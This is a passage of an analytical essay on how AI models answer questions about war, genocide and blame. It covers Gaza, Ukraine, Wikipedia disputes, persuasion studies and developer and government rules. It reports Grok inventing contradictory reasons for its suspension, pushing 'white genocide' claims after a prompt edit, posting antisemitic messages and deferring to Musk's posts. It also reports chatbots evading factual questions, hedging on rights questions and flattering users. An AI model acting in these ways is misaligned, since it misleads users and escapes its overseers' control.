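Scholarly opinion has moved towards the Commission's view. Omer Bartov, an Israeli-born historian of genocide, wrote in November 2023 that there was no proof of genocide in Gaza, but later concluded that Israel was committing it. In August 2025 the International Association of Genocide Scholars adopted a resolution that reached the same conclusion, with the support of a large majority of those who voted. Other historians, including Jeffrey Herf and Norman Goda, reject the charge. They argue that Israel was fighting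 to defeat Hamas, which had built its tunnels and bases among civilians. The historian Dirk Moses thinks the legal definition is the problem, because it lets states kill huge numbers of civilians for the sake of security without the killing counting as genocide.

Much of the disagreement is about whether Israel's stated aims, defeating Hamas and freeing the hostages, reasonably explain what its forces did. After the Myanmar judgment, Israel can't win just by showing it had such aims. Marieke de Hoon, a professor of international criminal law, told Reuters that the judges in that case relied on acts that military aims alone could not explain, such as sexual violence and attacks on children. For Gaza, the restrictions on food may matter more than any single airstrike, because a strike usually has a claimed target.

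Lawyers disagree about how much the Myanmar judgment helps South Africa's case against Israel. Mann (2026), in *After Myanmar*, thinks it considerably strengthens the legal case but may also make the judges more cautious when they rule on Israel. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, complain that the court has made genocide hard to tell apart from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In Anadolu's *Myanmar genocide ruling offers 'blueprint' for South Africa's case against Israel* (2026), Michael Becker, a former legal officer at the court, says the ruling shows South Africa what kinds of evidence may persuade the judges. He also warns against broad parallels, partly because of Hamas's strength and tactics.

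### What an assistant can say about it

Suppose a user asks whether Israel is committing genocide in Gaza. An answer could begin like this:

> A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, and several major human rights groups and many genocide scholars agree. Israel denies it and says its target was Hamas. Some historians and lawyers think that an intent to destroy the Palestinians has not been shown. The International Court of Justice is considering the question but is unlikely to rule before 2030.

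The first sentence gives the majority view among specialists, which "experts disagree" would hide. The answer keeps Israel's denial separate from scholars' doubts because an accused government would deny the charge whether or not it was true. Leaving out the scholars who have doubts would wrongly suggest that only Israel and its allies object. The last sentence explains why the legal question is still open, without implying that nobody can form a view until the judges rule.

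The answer should then describe what happened in words that don't depend on the label. By November 2026, the recorded death toll in Gaza was about 74,700, and international monitors had confirmed a famine there in 2025. The answer should also explain that conduct can be unlawful without being genocide. For example, Ehud Olmert, a former Israeli prime minister, has accused his country of war crimes but not of genocide.

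Comparing how an assistant describes Myanmar and Gaza is one way to check whether it is evenhanded. In October 2026, UN investigators had reported evidence of genocidal intent in both cases, the governments denied it, and the ICJ had not ruled on either. An assistant that wrote "the Rohingya genocide" but "the alleged genocide in Gaza", or the reverse, needed a reason based on the evidence. There may have been one, since the two campaigns differed in many ways, but the popularity of each phrase in the training text would not have been a good reason. The ICJ has since ruled on Myanmar, which makes different wording easier to justify.

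### Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article

Wikipedia's editors have argued publicly and at length about this wording. Under their neutrality policy, they should describe disputes without taking part in them. The policy's due-weight rule gives each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. Editors should also avoid stating seriously contested claims as facts, or facts as mere opinions.

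The article began in December 2023 as "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". In 2024, after a long debate, editors renamed it "Gaza genocide". By late 2025 its first sentence described the "intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" by Israel, without attributing the claim to anyone.

On 2 November 2025 Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, objected to its "Gaza genocide" article on the article's discussion page. In the statement, quoted by Gizmodo, he called the article "particularly egregious" and complained that it stated a highly contested claim in Wikipedia's own voice. He suggested opening with a sentence saying that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected" the characterisation, according to Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over 'Gaza genocide' page, citing anti-Israel bias*. He said he was writing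 in a personal capacity.

Many editors were unimpressed. A draft article for The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, records their replies. One editor said the wording was the latest consensus, reached after dozens of hours of discussion. Another asked why Wikipedia should give the largely impartial UN and human rights scholars the same weight as partisan commentators and governments. Wales answered, "Because that's what neutrality demands." He later commented that the Signpost draft might mislead readers about his views.

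His answer conflicts with Wikipedia's due-weight rule. A government's statement is evidence of its policy, not of whether a campaign meets the definition of genocide, and this applies to both South Africa's accusation and Israel's denial. The wording "described or rejected" would also create false balance, because it would not tell readers which of those bodies had examined the evidence or what most of them had concluded.

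But the editors' argument doesn't justify the sentence they were defending. Due weight can be a reason to give one view most of the space and the most prominent place, but it doesn't make a majority view an established fact, especially when the remaining dispute is about intent and a court is still hearing the case. The article would have met both Wales's objection and the editors' if its first sentence had named the UN Commission and the scholars' association and its second had covered Israel's denial and the pending case.

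Wales did not get the change he wanted. Some news outlets reported that he had locked the article, but a user called ScottishFinnishRadish had locked it on 28 October, five days before Wales posted his statement. A year later the article still had the same title, and its first sentence still stated the genocide as fact.

This affects assistants because chatbots get a large share of their information from Wikipedia, as Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says 'Gaza genocide' page lacked neutrality* (2025) notes. An assistant that paraphrases the first sentence of Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article repeats the editors' conclusion without the pages of argument behind it. Editors on the two sides also fight over the subject. In January 2025 Wikipedia's arbitration committee barred eight of them from it for misconduct, six pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israeli. An assistant would do better to follow the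 article's footnotes to the Commission's report and the court's orders.

### Grok's suspension

On 11 August 2025 X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly suspended Grok's account. When the account returned, Grok posted replies saying that it had been suspended for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. The replies cited findings by the ICJ, UN experts, Amnesty International and the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem as support. Other replies gave different reasons for the suspension, including a technical fault and X's rules on hateful conduct.

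Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok did not know why it had happened. He did not say what the error was, so outsiders can't rule out that posts about Gaza had set off a complaint or an automatic filter. But he was right about Grok, because a chatbot has no access to a platform's moderation records unless somebody provides it, and Grok's explanations contradicted one another. Some news reports nevertheless led with the explanation about genocide, as if it were reliable evidence of why the account had been suspended.

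Grok's claim about Gaza was easier to check. Amnesty, B'Tselem and some UN experts had concluded that Israel was committing genocide, though the UN Commission of Inquiry did not report until the following month. The ICJ had not ruled on the question. It had issued an order protecting Palestinians' rights while the case continued, which Grok described as a ruling that Israel was guilty.

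## Assigning blame, and whether an assistant should judge a war morally

A user who asks "Who is to blame for the war in Ukraine?" may want to know who attacked first, whether the attack was lawful, what led to it, or who did wrong. An assistant needs different evidence for each question and can be much surer of some answers than of others.

| What the user may be asking | Kind of question | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine |
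|---|---|---|
| Who acted first? | Fact | Russian forces crossed the border on 24 February 2022 |
| Was it lawful? | Law | Russia claimed self-defence, but the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to deplore its "aggression" |
| What brought it about? | Explanation | Scholars disagree about how much weight to give Vladimir Putin's ideas about Ukraine, NATO's expansion and Russian domestic politics |
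| Who did wrong? | Moral judgement | This depends on the other three answers and on when, if ever, a government may start a war |

Who struck first, who was right to fight and who broke the laws of war can have different answers. In June 1967 Israel struck first by bombing Egypt's airfields, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Historians agree on that sequence, but lawyers still argue about whether the attack was self-defence. Knowing who started a war also doesn't establish who shelled a particular market. A country can be right to fight and still fight unlawfully, because the laws of war bind attackers and defenders alike.

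### How an explanation becomes an excuse

Russian officials and some Western scholars say that NATO's expansion caused the invasion of Ukraine. That could be partly true without excusing the invasion, because something can make an invasion more likely without giving the invader a right to invade. Resentment of the Treaty of Versailles helped Hitler gain power, and historians can say so without excusing the invasion of Poland.

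"Russia was forced to respond to NATO's expansion" offers a cause for the invasion and also implies that Russia had no alternative and that NATO was at fault. An assistant can examine these claims separately. Moscow had objected for years to the prospect of Ukraine joining NATO, which supports the causal claim. But Finland more than doubled NATO's land border with Russia when it joined in 2023, and Russia didn't invade. People who stress NATO's role reply that Ukraine matters far more to Moscow, and that the Russian army was already fighting there. None of this evidence bears on whether the invasion was lawful.

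People also make the opposite mistake, rejecting an explanation because it sounds like an excuse. In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council that the Hamas attack had not happened "in a vacuum" and spoke of decades of occupation. He added that Palestinian grievances could not justify the attack, and that the attack could not justify collective punishment of Palestinians. Israel's ambassador to the UN called on him to resign. An assistant that sees only a short extract of the speech could easily miss the sentences that followed the "vacuum" remark.

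### Five assistants on the war in Ukraine

On 21 July 2026 Russia Matters, a Harvard project, put the same nine questions to chatbots from five countries: Claude (United States), Mistral (France), DeepSeek (China), Alice (Russia) and Lapathoniia (Ukraine).

When asked which leader or country started the war, four of the five chatbots named Russia or Putin. Alice replied, in Russian, that it could be mistaken on some topics and that it was best to remain silent. When prompted to respond in English, it answered "Russia". The chatbots also differed on when the war started, with Lapathoniia choosing 2014 and the rest 2022. But all five mentioned both years, so the difference was over what to count as the war rather than what happened.

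Their answers about who bears responsibility for the war's continuation differed much more.

| Assistant | Who is responsible | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Primarily Russia | It could withdraw at any time |
| Lapathoniia | Russia | It invaded Crimea and backed separatists |
| DeepSeek | Russia and Ukraine | Both keep fighting, and arms suppliers indirectly prolong the war |
| Mistral | Russia, Ukraine and Western nations | Russia "for escalating", Ukraine "for resisting", the West for its military aid |
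| Alice | No answer | It could be mistaken |

(The project's own summary says that Mistral pointed to Russia, but the transcript it published shows otherwise.)

Mistral's answer uses the word "responsibility", which suggests that Ukraine is to blame for resisting. Ukraine's resistance does help to explain why the war continues, since the fighting would probably stop if Ukraine surrendered. But the UN Charter gives an invaded country the right to defend itself, and by Mistral's reasoning the French Resistance shared responsibility for prolonging the Second World War.

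Claude handled the same material better. It gave its own answer and a reason, then reported that "some analysts" think Ukraine's refusal to cede territory and Western arms have prolonged the fighting, while others see Western support as a response to Ukraine's right of self-defence. On responsibility for starting the war, it mentioned NATO's expansion but added that claims of provocation "don't establish legal justification". DeepSeek also mentioned NATO but didn't say whether it would excuse anything. But Claude didn't name any of the analysts, so a user can't tell whether they are historians or former Russian officials.

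Mistral's clumsy wording touches on a serious moral question. Philosophers who write about just wars have long asked whether a government may keep sending people to die when it has little chance of success. A person can believe that Ukraine should accept a bad peace and still blame Russia alone for the war. An assistant should be able to explain that position, but it can't if it treats every reason the war continues as grounds for blame.

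Alice would not say who was responsible for starting the war, which shows how a refusal to judge can extend to a refusal to state facts. Yet when asked about the date, it said that Russia had launched a large-scale military operation, and when asked whether the conflict is a war, it mentioned "an act of aggression under international law". The filter that probably removed Alice's answer about Bucha may also have removed its answer about responsibility.

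A milder version appeared in older Western models. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* describes a test of models from 2024 and early 2025 on questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers thought these questions deserved direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Those models are long out of date, but the results show that training a model to be careful about party politics can make it hedge on principles that most governments have endorsed.

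Russia Matters asked each question once, in English, on one day, using free accounts. Chatbots' answers vary from one conversation to the next, so Mistral might have blamed only Russia if asked again. The same caution applies to the answers about who benefits from the war, in which DeepSeek and Claude each left out their developer's home country. DeepSeek named the United States, Turkey and North Korea but not China, while Claude named China and India but not the United States.

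### Do the reporters' arguments apply to assistants?

Reporters such as Amanpour and Lowery argue that journalists should name wrongdoing plainly once the facts establish it. Some of their reasoning applies at least as well to an assistant. Investigators have established that Russian soldiers shot civilians in Bucha, some of whom had their hands tied, and an assistant can read the same findings as a columnist. Unlike war reporters, it also doesn't need commanders to let it through checkpoints.

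They also argue that silence helps the stronger side. Elie Wiesel, who survived Auschwitz, said in his 1986 Nobel speech that "neutrality helps the oppressor, never the victim". *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* makes a similar point about inaction, including in international conflicts. This argument is more convincing for governments deciding whether to send weapons than for an assistant answering questions. Models don't always favour the side with the stronger army. Chupilkin found that they favoured Ukraine in all 112 languages. An assistant gives the killers little help if it says who killed whom but withholds its moral verdict, and much more if it withholds the facts.

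One objection to an assistant judging a war morally is that it has witnessed nothing. Martin Bell based his right to call for intervention in Bosnia on having spent three and a half years there. But judges don't witness the crimes they try either, and an assistant can draw on hundreds of witnesses' accounts, while a correspondent hears a few dozen. Its main disadvantage is that it can't ask those witnesses follow-up questions.

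Accountability is a bigger problem. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, point out that people trust senior professionals to use their judgement partly because someone can sue them, sack them or take away their licence, and that Claude faces none of this. An AI company could partly address this by taking responsibility for its assistant's verdicts, as many newspapers do for editorials they print without a byline. However, anyone can read and criticise an editorial, while an assistant gives its verdicts in millions of private conversations and words them differently each time, so critics would have no fixed text to hold the company to.

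An assistant may also adjust its verdict to please the user. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) found flattering, face-saving behaviour in almost all of their conversations with GPT-4o. If a model condemns Israel when talking to Palestinians and Hamas's backers when talking to Israelis, and excuses the user's own side each time, both groups will think that an impartial machine agrees with them. This inconsistency would be harder to notice than if a columnist did the same in print.

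Finally, one system speaks to people on every side of a war. Suppose that 101 columnists each have a 70% chance of judging a war correctly and judge it independently. The majority will almost certainly be right, and people who read several of them will notice that they disagree. If everybody instead asks one assistant that is also right 70% of the time, there is a 30% chance that everybody hears the wrong verdict. Real columnists copy one another and follow the same politicians, so they are less reliable as a group than this suggests. An assistant's factual errors also reach everybody, but evidence such as weapon fragments or satellite images can expose them, while no such evidence can show that a moral verdict was wrong.

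### How far chatbots change political opinions

The danger of a wrong verdict depends on how much chatbots influence their users. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with models instructed to persuade them. Opinions moved by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

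The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, but less accurate. With that instruction, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. In a conversation about a war, many of the extra claims might come from whichever army had published the most.

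Election results varied more. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from campaign advertising. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), whereas most people who ask about a war do not expect the AI to argue for a position.

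Chatbots can also shift opinions about a war. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, had 811 American adults talk to GPT-4o about US support for Ukraine for up to six minutes. Some talked to a version instructed to move them towards the middle of the scale. Polarisation was about 20 percentage points lower among them than in the control group, and the difference was still statistically significant a month later. But the control group's "neutral" chatbot was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their existing opinions, so some of the difference may have come from that chatbot hardening people's views.

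Other methods do this about as well as chatbots. In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter found that GPT-4o, paid human persuaders and a plain list of arguments each reduced polarisation by roughly 10 points. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) likewise reports no distinguishable difference between chatbots and a video of a human advocate among 5,198 people, either immediately or five weeks later. Assistants differ from other methods in that huge numbers of people already consult them, often for help making up their minds.

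Persuasion can also affect what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that led people to act most, so a survey of users' opinions could miss part of an assistant's influence.

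### Influence without persuasion, and moral advice

Most assistants have no instructions to persuade anyone about a war, so experiments without such instructions are more relevant. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans accounts of a 1919 strike and of student protests in 1968. People who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries were afterward 0.1 points more liberal on a five-point scale than people who read Wikipedia's. The summaries were factually accurate, so the difference came from framing and emphasis. The effect is small, and the study covered only two events.

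Frantzi and colleagues found something similar in spoken conversations about feminism with 616 people in Britain. GPT-4o shifted opinions in a pro-feminist direction even when it had no assigned position. Its flattery affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that seemingly neutral chatbots that emphasised different values shifted people's preferences about the US budget. An assistant that never gives a moral verdict can therefore still influence users' moral views, for example by choosing which deaths to describe first.

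Explicit moral advice seems to sway people strongly, at least on hard questions. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Each person first read advice for or against pushing. When the advice came from ChatGPT without a reason, 77% of those advised to push the stranger said it was right, compared with 23% of those advised against it. Neither adding an argument nor attributing the advice to a human "moral advisor" made a significant difference. The researchers suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a painful dilemma.

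If this is also true of war, an assistant can't make its verdicts safe by explaining them, because many users will accept them whatever the explanation. But the trolley dilemma is designed to be hard, and people usually don't need help deciding whether it was wrong for soldiers to shoot tied-up civilians.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested more everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. Chatbots tried to make people harsher about acts they had rated as mild and more lenient about acts they had rated as serious. On a nine-point scale, the average rating of the mild acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. The average for the serious acts fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. The study had only 53 participants, and extreme ratings tend to move towards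 the middle when people rate the same acts again. The researchers say they ruled this out, but a larger study should assign the direction of persuasion at random.

Openly taking sides can also make an assistant less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic misconceptions with ChatGPT, and those who had first read that it was biased against their party were harder to persuade. If an assistant condemned one side's war aims, that side's supporters might be less willing to believe it about who hit a school.

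### Approximating neutrality

Even the middle of a scale is a political position. Walter defined the moderate view as keeping the "current level of support" for Ukraine, which in December 2024 meant large American aid packages. A year later, after the Trump administration had sharply cut that aid, the same words described a very different policy. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues more generally that moderate opinions are still opinions, and that neutrality itself assumes values such as tolerance. But it follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, so an assistant can be more or less neutral without being completely neutral.

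The paper proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, where the assistant could refuse, give related information without answering, set out all reasonable views, or label a slanted answer as slanted. Three apply to a whole system, which could answer everyone alike, reflect each user's own leanings, or publish an account of its biases. The last relies on competition between many systems with different biases, like that between newspapers.

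Of these approaches, answering everyone alike comes closest to evenhandedness on questions about war. Reflecting each user's leanings would give Russians and Ukrainians different accounts of the war, which models already do to some extent by accident when a question is asked in a different language. Setting out all reasonable views suits policy questions, but the paper warns that it can produce false balance. Competition between systems helps only people who can compare them, and someone in Moscow whose phone came with Alice may never see what Claude or Lapathoniia would have answered.

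### Why the Red Cross keeps silent

Humanitarian organisations are the best-known defenders of silence in wartime. The Red Cross movement has separate principles of impartiality and neutrality. Impartiality means helping people according to need alone. Neutrality means not taking sides in the fighting or joining in political controversies, so that all sides will trust the movement.

Impartiality, like evenhandedness, means applying the same standard to each side, which can produce very unequal results. If one side has nine tenths of the wounded, it should get about nine tenths of the bandages. Neutrality is a means to an end, such as access to prisoners. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits prisoners of war and usually reports what it finds only to the authorities holding them, because a government that expected public criticism might not let the ICRC back in.

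The ICRC may break this silence about grave and repeated violations if private approaches have failed and publicity would help the victims. It also applies the law openly, for instance by calling the West Bank occupied. Silence can be a terrible mistake. In October 1942, the ICRC's leaders decided against a public appeal about the treatment of civilians, although they knew that Germany was deporting Jews. The ICRC now regards its response to the Holocaust as its greatest failure.

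An assistant doesn't visit prisoners, so it can't justify silence about blame by the aid that silence lets it deliver. It may have a weaker reason of the same kind if people on both sides need to trust it. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used a process involving AI to write joint statements in 2024, and that at least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with the results. These people already wanted to work together, but a tool that began by declaring one nation guilty would probably still have lost some of them. That is a good reason for a mediation tool not to assign blame, but it doesn't apply when a student who isn't negotiating with anyone asks about Bucha.

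### When to give a moral verdict

The case for reticence is strongest when people can agree on every fact and still reasonably disagree, as they can about whether Ukraine should give up land for a ceasefire. An assistant can explain the reasoning of people who most want to stop the killing soon and of people who most fear rewarding an invasion, and add what is known about how earlier ceasefires with Russia went. A verdict would give the user no new evidence. It might replace the user's own judgement, as ChatGPT's advice seems to have done in the trolley experiment, and it would do so for millions of people at once.

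The same approach fails badly for atrocities. Saying "If you value civilians' lives, the killings in Bucha were wrong" treats the value of those lives as a matter of taste. Declining to call the killings wrong suggests that decent people might approve of them, which is a moral version of false balance. An assistant that withholds a verdict still influences users through framing and emphasis, but users can at least argue with an open verdict. Assistants readily say that slavery was wrong, and it would be odd for them to stop making such judgments only when the government responsible is still in power.

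These arguments are compatible if an assistant judges particular acts more readily than whole wars. Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions, which forbid murdering civilians and torturing prisoners, so an assistant that condemns such acts isn't imposing one side's morality on the other. Before condemning an act, it should have independent evidence that the act happened and of who did it. It should be equally plain about every army's acts and give the same judgement to whoever asks.

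Many acts of war are harder to judge, because the law requires commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage. If the Pentagon's findings on Minab showed that officers had recognised the building as a working school and fired anyway, an assistant could condemn the strike as plainly as the killings in Bucha. If the officers had relied on an old map, the moral question would be how carefully they should have checked it.

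## What AI companies and governments tell assistants to do

Developers decide much of how an assistant handles a war before any user asks about it. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document describing how their models should behave, and use it in training. Companies add instructions in system prompts, which precede every conversation. Governments also set conditions, as buyers of AI models or as regulators.

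The strike on the sports hall in Lamerd is a good test of these rules, because US Central Command denied it while *The New York Times* and BBC Verify identified the missile as American. If a user asks who hit the hall, an assistant that put neutrality first would give both accounts similar space, while one that put accuracy first would say the evidence points to the United States and then report the denial. This is delicate for American AI companies because the government that issued the denial also buys and regulates their models.

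### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI announced a major revision of its document, the Model Spec, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The revision encouraged models to give thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has more detailed rules. Under these, an assistant should answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources. Where there are several significant views, it should describe them fairly and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" when no valid opposing view exists. An assistant asked about Lamerd should therefore put accuracy first and give the evidence about the missile more space than the denial.

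However, acceptance and evidence can conflict. In October 2002, many governments and reporters accepted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, though the evidence was weak. In wartime, most people in a country may believe their own army. OpenAI doesn't explain whether acceptance or evidence should take priority in such cases, or whose acceptance counts.

OpenAI says an assistant should usually answer moral questions by setting out laws, norms and differing views without taking a stance. But it should state clearly that fundamental human rights violations are wrong, for example when asked "Is genocide justified?" or "Should slavery be legal?" Those questions are easy because hardly anybody openly defends genocide or slavery. Someone who asks about Gaza usually wants to know whether Israel's campaign is genocide, and the examples don't show how to answer that. OpenAI's rule on loaded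 words is more useful. An assistant should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting someone or citing a source, which is close to the BBC's rule on "terrorist".

OpenAI also argues that declining to discuss a polarising event "is itself a form of agenda" because it endorses the prevailing account. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). That guidance would apply if a user asked why Iran bombed its own sports hall.

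The objectivity rule is a default that developers who build products on OpenAI's models can override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that users may not know about the instruction. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that only an explicit instruction can override objectivity, and promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. A defence ministry that built a public information chatbot on an OpenAI model would count as a developer, so this promise wouldn't protect the chatbot's users, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception.

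OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. The document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models do, so an answer that breaks a rule may reflect a gap in training.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement than on detailed rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to "maintain factual accuracy and comprehensiveness" on politically sensitive topics. It also asks Claude to present several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus", a condition it does not place on accuracy. It treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. If investigators broadly agree about Lamerd, Claude should therefore name the United States and mention the denial.

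Askell and colleagues also hope that Claude will be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy" by users across the political spectrum. "Rightly" matters because an assistant could gain that reputation by never telling anyone anything unwelcome. But "political spectrum" suits arguments between left and right better than wars between countries. For example, Republicans and Democrats could both accept an answer about Lamerd that Iranians see as a cover-up.

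Anthropic's system prompts add narrower instructions. In the version of 9 November 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to state "settled facts and broad consensus plainly" and to add no verdict of its own on contested matters. This rule appears in a paragraph about politicians, candidates and parties, though it would be a sensible rule for wars. On other contested political subjects, Anthropic asks Claude to be cautious about sharing opinions. It also lets Claude decline to give a one-word answer to a complex question.

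Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) instructs the model to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after June 2026 that it can't check by searching. This would stop it from guessing on the first day of an attack. But a user could easily hear "I can't verify that" as doubt about whether the attack happened, when it describes the limits of the assistant's knowledge. The prompt partly addresses this by having Claude mention its cut-off date and suggest a web search.

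Operators, the businesses that build on Claude, can switch off balanced perspectives, for example to run a debate-practice app. They have less freedom to make Claude deceive people. Anthropic says Claude should refuse to help with illegitimate uses of power, including undermining citizens' access to accurate information, even if Anthropic itself asks. A ministry could have Claude write a one-sided speech about a war, but Claude should refuse to help hide a strike from the public. However, Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models. The company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, and a government might well buy one of those.

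### Google and xAI

Google has published less about how Gemini should behave. It says publicly that Gemini is meant to give several viewpoints by default on divisive subjects that authoritative sources or expert consensus can't settle, unless the user asks for a particular side. On Lamerd, Gemini would put accuracy ahead of neutrality if it treated the two news organisations' findings as authoritative. Otherwise, it would give the user a list of viewpoints.

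Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people in its pictures, but in February 2024, when users asked for German soldiers in 1943, it produced black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and admitted that its tuning hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. A well-meant instruction to show a range of views on a war can fail in the same way when investigators have already identified the missile used in an attack.

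The instructions xAI has published for Grok since July 2025 focus on sources. For controversial questions, Grok should "search for a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders". It should also assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and shouldn't avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". Grok should therefore state a well-supported finding about Lamerd even if it seems impolite. But choosing sources to represent each party is a poor way to find out who fired a missile, because the people who examined the fragments may not represent any party. Grok also has to distinguish a newspaper's opinion from its analysis of a weapon, or it could discount BBC Verify's work as media bias.

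One version from July 2025 calls for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". That is good advice for questions about crime rates or vaccines, but early evidence about an attack often comes from a few survivors' accounts. Investigators treat such accounts as evidence after comparing them with one another and with the damage.

European regulators may learn more about these instructions than users do. According to *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, companies including Google and xAI have signed a voluntary EU code that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a specification of how their most powerful models should behave. The specification must cover the system prompt, the topics a model should refuse and how it ranks its principles. The companies don't have to publish all of it.

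### How edits changed Grok's answers

In May 2025 Grok began telling users of X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they asked about something else, such as a baseball player's earnings. South African crime figures don't support the claim. xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the system prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on, as *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported. Grok had gone from ordinary answers to political ones within hours, with no retraining and the same search tools.

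The published prompts were incomplete. In July Grok posted antisemitic messages, which xAI blamed partly on an instruction describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this text was missing from the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand.

The same month, Willison asked Grok 4 to say in one word which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". According to xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked for what the company or Musk might have said. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis". The earlier prompt hadn't told Grok to consult Musk's views, so reading the published instructions would not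 have revealed his influence.

In February 2025, users found that xAI had instructed Grok 3 to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk was working for the US government at the time. VentureBeat's *xAI’s new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* cites a critic's warning that xAI could become a propaganda arm of the government.

A source filter is probably a greater danger in wartime than the edit that caused the "white genocide" replies. Users noticed those replies almost at once because they were so strange. But if an instruction hid investigations of American strikes, Grok's answer could accurately state that its search found only Central Command's account of Lamerd, and it would look merely cautious. These cases all come from one company, so they don't show how often developers make such edits. Few large AI companies besides xAI and Anthropic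 publish their system prompts, so similar edits elsewhere would be harder to spot.

### What the US government requires of the models it buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order setting two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for language models that federal agencies buy. In December the Office of Management and Budget issued instructions to agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Models must "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". They must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

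The Office of Management and Budget doesn't rank truth-seeking and neutrality, but the two principles mostly apply to different things. Who made the missile at Lamerd is a factual question, so the truth-seeking principle should apply. Neutrality would matter only if an official thought that blaming the American military was ideological. The order's example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which doesn't help identify what would count as a dogma in a war.

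The rules have some force. Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies had to change existing contracts as well as new ones, and had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal policies. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) applied the principles to its own purchases. Under the order, a company that loses a contract for breaking the rules may also have to pay for removing its model. The agency that bought the model judges whether it complies, and that agency may be part of the government whose conduct is in question.

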